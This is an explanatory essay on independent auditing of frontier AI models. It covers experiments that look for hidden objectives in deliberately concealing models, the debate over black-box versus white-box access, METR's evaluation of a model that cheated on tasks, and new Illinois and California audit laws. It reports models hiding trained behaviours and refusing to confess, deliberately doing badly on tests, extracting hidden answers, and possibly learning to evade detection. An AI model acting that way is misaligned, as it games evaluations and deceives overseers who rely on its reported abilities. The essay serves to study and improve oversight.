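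So people who look hard can still find an aim that a model has learned to hide. The experiment is weaker evidence about real models. The researchers had planted the objective, so there was certainly something to find, whereas the auditor of a commercial model may spend weeks on a false lead or wrongly accuse a company. With one model and four teams, it is also hard to tell how much a team's success depended on its access and how much on its skill, and the same people cannot try again with different tools once they know the answer.

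### Fifty-six models with something to hide

Sheshadri and colleagues ran the exercise on a larger scale, with an AI agent in place of the human teams. They trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They trained some versions on examples of the behaviour and others on documents describing it. They then trained every version not to confess, using a stronger method for half of them.

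The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most tests it also had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each tool. The table shows some of the results.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
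|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| The model continues many raw pieces of text | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's messages | 53.2% |
| The auditor supplies the first words of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an existing auditing program | 30.9% |
| Changes to the model's internal activity that push it towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are black-box methods in which a second language model writes a varied set of prompts. Without the second model, these methods did no better than chat, partly because the agent often didn't use them. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never tried it.

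One hidden behaviour was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers while treating everyone else normally. An auditor could expose this with a paired test that varied the user's employer, but the agent rarely thought of doing so, and none of the white-box tools helped. When another tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies. In the versions with weaker concealment training, it found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

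White-box tools helped with some models. With one version that was secretly sceptical of AI regulation, the auditing agent found the behaviour in 1 run of 16 using chat alone. It found it in 8 using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can label, but in 15 using either of two black-box tools. On the models with the stronger concealment training, the white-box tools on average did slightly worse than chat alone. The hardest models to audit had learned by example and had the stronger concealment training. The agent succeeded with them in only 22.2 per cent of runs, and no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

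These success rates come from lenient scoring, because the agent needed only one correct guess out of ten. An auditor who gave a company ten suspicions without knowing which was true would achieve little. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that behaviours added by brief extra training may be easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely. Most of the team belonged to Anthropic or its fellowship programme, but they released the models and the agent, so others can repeat the tests.

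### Is it enough to question the model?

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued for much deeper access than the best tools in AuditBench need. They point out that nobody can try every possible input, so a black-box auditor learns only how the model answers the questions she thinks to ask. A developer who knows her questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. The auditor also can't test the parts of a product separately. If a filter blocks a model's worst answers, for instance, she can't tell what the model would do without it.

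Casper and colleagues also argue that white-box access can provide evidence that a problem is absent. Suppose an auditor suspects that a model panders to its users' politics. She can find examples of pandering by asking the model questions, but a hundred even-handed answers would not rule it out. With access to the internals, she can train a simple classifier to predict from the model's internal activity whether a user has said they are liberal or conservative. If the classifier fails, the model is unlikely to be adjusting its answers to the user's politics. If it succeeds, that would prove less, because a model may encode a user's politics without using them in its answers. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect.

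On one definition, white-box access includes permission to train the model further. Developers try to train harmful abilities out of their models, but training on a small number of new examples can bring some of them back. An auditor with this permission can test which harmful abilities someone who stole the model could restore.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit because it shows directly how the system behaves in practice, works regardless of what is inside the model, and carries fewer risks than deeper access. This is compatible with Casper's argument, since the minimum may not be enough. In another experiment that Sheshadri and colleagues cite, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

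AuditBench gives reason to doubt that today's white-box tools justify the risk of sharing a model's internals in every audit. Auditors would still need more than a public chat window to use its best tools, which require control over the raw text that enters the model, including the markers that show who is speaking. A company could easily refuse to give them that control.

AuditBench also did not test what Casper and colleagues call "outside-the-box" access, meaning training data, documents, code and the results of internal tests. This may be the most useful kind of access for finding value judgements. The researchers who examined the health-care score needed to know that it predicted cost, but they did not need its internal weights. For a language model, the equivalent would be the instructions given to the people who rated its answers and a description of those people. Casper and colleagues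 note that knowing the raters were unrepresentative can help an auditor look for particular biases.

### One model with three scores

Even with good access, evaluators have to decide what to count, and their decision can greatly change the result. In June 2026, METR (2026), an American research organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time.

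GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
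| Discards the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Estimate beyond the tests' reliable range |

Suppose a model attempts 20 long tasks. It cheats on 10, and of the other 10 it solves 6 and fails 4. If the evaluator counts cheating as failure, the model's success rate is 6/20, or 30 per cent. If the evaluator discards the attempts that involved cheating, the rate is 6/10, or 60 per cent, and if cheating counts as success, it is 16/20, or 80 per cent. Only the first rate is below the 50 per cent that defines the horizon, so whether tasks of this length are counted as within the model's reach depends on how the evaluator scores cheating.

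The best rule depends on the purpose of the test. A company that wants working software should count cheating as failure, because a stolen answer is useless on a job where nobody has written the answer yet. But that rule may understate the most a model could do, since the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting cheating as success probably overstates it by much more, because finding a hidden answer is a different skill from doing weeks of work. Discarding the attempts is neutral only if the tasks the model cheats on are no harder than the rest. It also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

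Inductive risk arises here too, because underestimating a dangerous model may let a company release it too early, and overestimating a model may delay a useful product. METR published all three figures and said that none was a robust measurement, much as Jeffrey wanted scientists to report probabilities and leave the verdict to others. It also noted that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the amount of cheating also partly reflects the evaluator's choices.

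METR did give a verdict on safety. It did not believe that GPT-5.6 Sol could fully automate AI research, or that the model reached the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. Since METR could not rely on the time horizon, it based this verdict partly on the long-term trend in AI and partly on other test scores that OpenAI supplied. The verdict may well be right, but an outsider can't treat it as fully independent of the company.

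### What METR could see and say

OpenAI gave METR more than ordinary black-box access. METR could read the model's raw reasoning and test both the final model and a "railfree" version, presumably one without some of the usual safeguards. OpenAI also answered questions and told METR about incidents inside the company. The outside audits that Casper and colleagues knew of in early 2024 had involved only black-box access and a few documents, such as short published descriptions of a model.

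METR carried out the evaluation under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says both sides understood informally that the review was to check for confidential information, and that it changed none of its conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on private information. METR therefore warns the public not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". METR's earlier report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max included a similar notice.

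METR deserves credit for saying this openly. The arrangement still makes a reassuring report hard to interpret, because readers cannot know whether the company would have approved an alarming one. METR adds that if future models misbehave less visibly, they may only have learned to avoid detection, and that evaluators could not tell without deep access to a company's internal systems.

### What Illinois will require

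Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. It is the first American state law to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the text of the law, covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. From 2028, these companies must hire an auditor every year.

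The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment must not depend on the results. These rules remove the crudest conflicts of interest, but an auditor who hopes for next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient.

The Act gives the auditor access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require auditors to read the material on its premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. The Act requires developers to describe how they secure the parameters of unreleased models, but it does not specify whether the auditor may inspect a model's parameters or run tests on it. Auditors and developers may therefore disagree about whether either is necessary.

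The auditor's report must describe any material departures from the law's requirements and assess the company's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. The state's attorney general is also entitled only to a redacted copy, so it is unclear who could catch a developer that redacted a finding merely because it was embarrassing. Confidentiality rules could bind the auditor, and the Act's whistleblower protection covers employees, so it probably doesn't extend to an outside auditor.

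A bad report does not in itself require the developer to change anything or withdraw a model. The attorney general can sue a developer that breaks its own safety framework, makes misleading statements or skips the audit. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. Publicity may therefore matter more than the fine, which makes the redactions important. New York's hiring law has also shown that an audit requirement achieves little when the regulator barely checks compliance.

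The Act leaves the main value judgements to the developer. Each company writes its own framework, including the thresholds at which it considers a model's abilities dangerous, and the auditor checks whether the company followed the framework. A company with lax thresholds could still comply fully. Ragnedda and Ruiu criticise audits that begin after an institution has chosen its objective, and their criticism also applies here.

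The legislature also made a value judgement when it defined the harm. A "catastrophic risk" must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control. A model that rejected older applicants at thousands of employers would not count, however many people it affected. It is reasonable for a safety law to start with disasters, but these audits are unlikely to uncover the kinds of choices that the audits in Allegheny and Amsterdam did.

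### California's approach and the federal promises

California decided to regulate the auditors first. SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, requires a state agency to publish criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The agency must also develop procedures for suspending them or ending their designation, taking into account matters including conflicts of interest and misleading reports.

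The law does not require developers to hire one of these organisations. A developer that does will choose and pay the auditor, and the payment may not depend on the findings. The law gives the auditor no right of access and does not require individual audits to be published, so the contract determines what the auditor may see and whether the audit is published. The law's main incentive is that if somebody sues a company over harm, its audit to a recognised standard will be relevant, though not conclusive, evidence. This could encourage audits, but it could also encourage companies to look for an easy one.

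The governor signed AB 1405 at the same time, CIO Dive reports. According to CalMatters, the law creates a public register of AI auditors by 2029, through which people can report an auditor's misconduct. After that, unregistered auditors may not sell or carry out the audits the law covers. A register would make it easier to notice an auditor who never fails a client, like the one Gerchick and colleagues found in New York.

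The federal government has relied on voluntary arrangements and has kept an important one secret. Forlini reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) that officials had reviewed a framework for evaluating models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but would not publish it. In September a group of advocates asked the president to release it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). There are good reasons to keep some test questions secret, since a developer could train a model to pass them. But those reasons don't apply to the standard itself, which the public needs to see to judge whether an evaluator asked for enough.

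In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this, according to the news agency ANI. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that covers internal controls and external auditors, the Associated Press reported. The accord is not legally enforceable, so a bad finding has no legal consequence under it.

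The pledges could matter more than the accord. An evaluator who works inside a company can watch staff make decisions about training, instead of testing a model shortly before its release. That would go some way towards the deep access METR considers necessary. But a company can withdraw a promise, and an embedded evaluator depends on its continued goodwill. A written right to publish unwelcome conclusions would be a better sign of independence than a position inside the company.

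### Deep access without leaks

Developers have a serious argument against deep access, which is that a model's parameters could be stolen. A competitor who obtained them would get the product of an enormous investment, a criminal could use them without the company's safeguards, and nobody could recall the stolen copy. The risk is therefore greater than in most of the earlier cases, where the secret was a list of inputs or a commercial formula.

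Casper and colleagues propose ways for auditors to test a model without receiving a copy. A developer can keep the model on its own computers and let auditors run white-box tests remotely, which gives them most of the benefits of having a copy. Alternatively, auditors can write their tests on a mock model and submit them for the developer to run on the real one. Amsterdam ran the journalists' code in much the same way, but the journalists had to trust the results.

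Remote access is difficult to design well. Some measurements of a model's internal activity could let an auditor reconstruct its parameters, so the developer needs a way to refuse particular requests. But it could also use security as an excuse to refuse an awkward test. Casper and colleagues therefore want a process for settling such disputes. Whoever settles them would have to come from outside both organisations to be credible.

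Supervised access on the developer's premises avoids some of these problems. Auditors can examine the model directly on the company's machines and leave without a copy. Casper and colleagues point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear sites. They also cite financial auditors, who see confidential records under contracts and laws that punish leaks and conflicts of interest. They think auditors may pose less risk to trade secrets than a company's own researchers, whom competitors regularly try to recruit.

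On-site access seems the best compromise for the most capable models, and Illinois already allows developers to insist on it. The restrictions on note-taking need more care, because an auditor who cannot keep her notes has to rely on memory when the company disputes a number, and nobody can check her analysis later. The developer could instead store her notes and code on its premises in a sealed file that a court or regulator could open.

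### Who would do the work

Deep access is of little use without auditors who know how to use it. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* quotes Didech, a sponsor of the Illinois law, who was confident that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the audits. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* was more cautious, noting that the 2028 start left about a year and a half to build the expertise. California's Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 premature because there were no objective standards for judging auditors, according to a hearing summary on Citizen Portal.

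The Chamber represents businesses that may not want audits, but research supports part of its complaint. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviews 58 documents on audits that examine how an AI system works with other components, systems or its surroundings. Nearly two-thirds proposed or conceptualised an approach instead of applying an existing one, and fewer than a third covered general-purpose, generative or multi-modal systems. Limited access often shaped what the auditors did. The researchers searched for documents in late 2024, so practice has probably improved since.

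Their review also identifies a gap in the new laws. A model can pass every test at its developer and still cause harm once another company uses it with its own data, instructions and staff. Davis and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 57.3 per cent of measures for responsible AI examine the model alone, while 3 per cent examine the whole system. An audit of a frontier developer would reveal little about an employer that lists its applicants alphabetically and asks the model to choose one.

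The shortage of auditors is a reason to start with the few companies that the Illinois law covers rather than wait. Auditors can hardly gain experience with frontier models without access to them, and standards tend to follow practice. Independence may be the harder problem, because many people who understand these models well have worked for the companies that build them or hope to.

Illinois could reduce the pressure on auditors by assigning them to developers itself. This would require little new administration. Large developers already pay fees to cover the cost of administering the Act, and the legislature could add the cost of the audits to those fees. A developer could still object to a particular firm on security grounds, but it could no longer choose the firm it expected to be most lenient.
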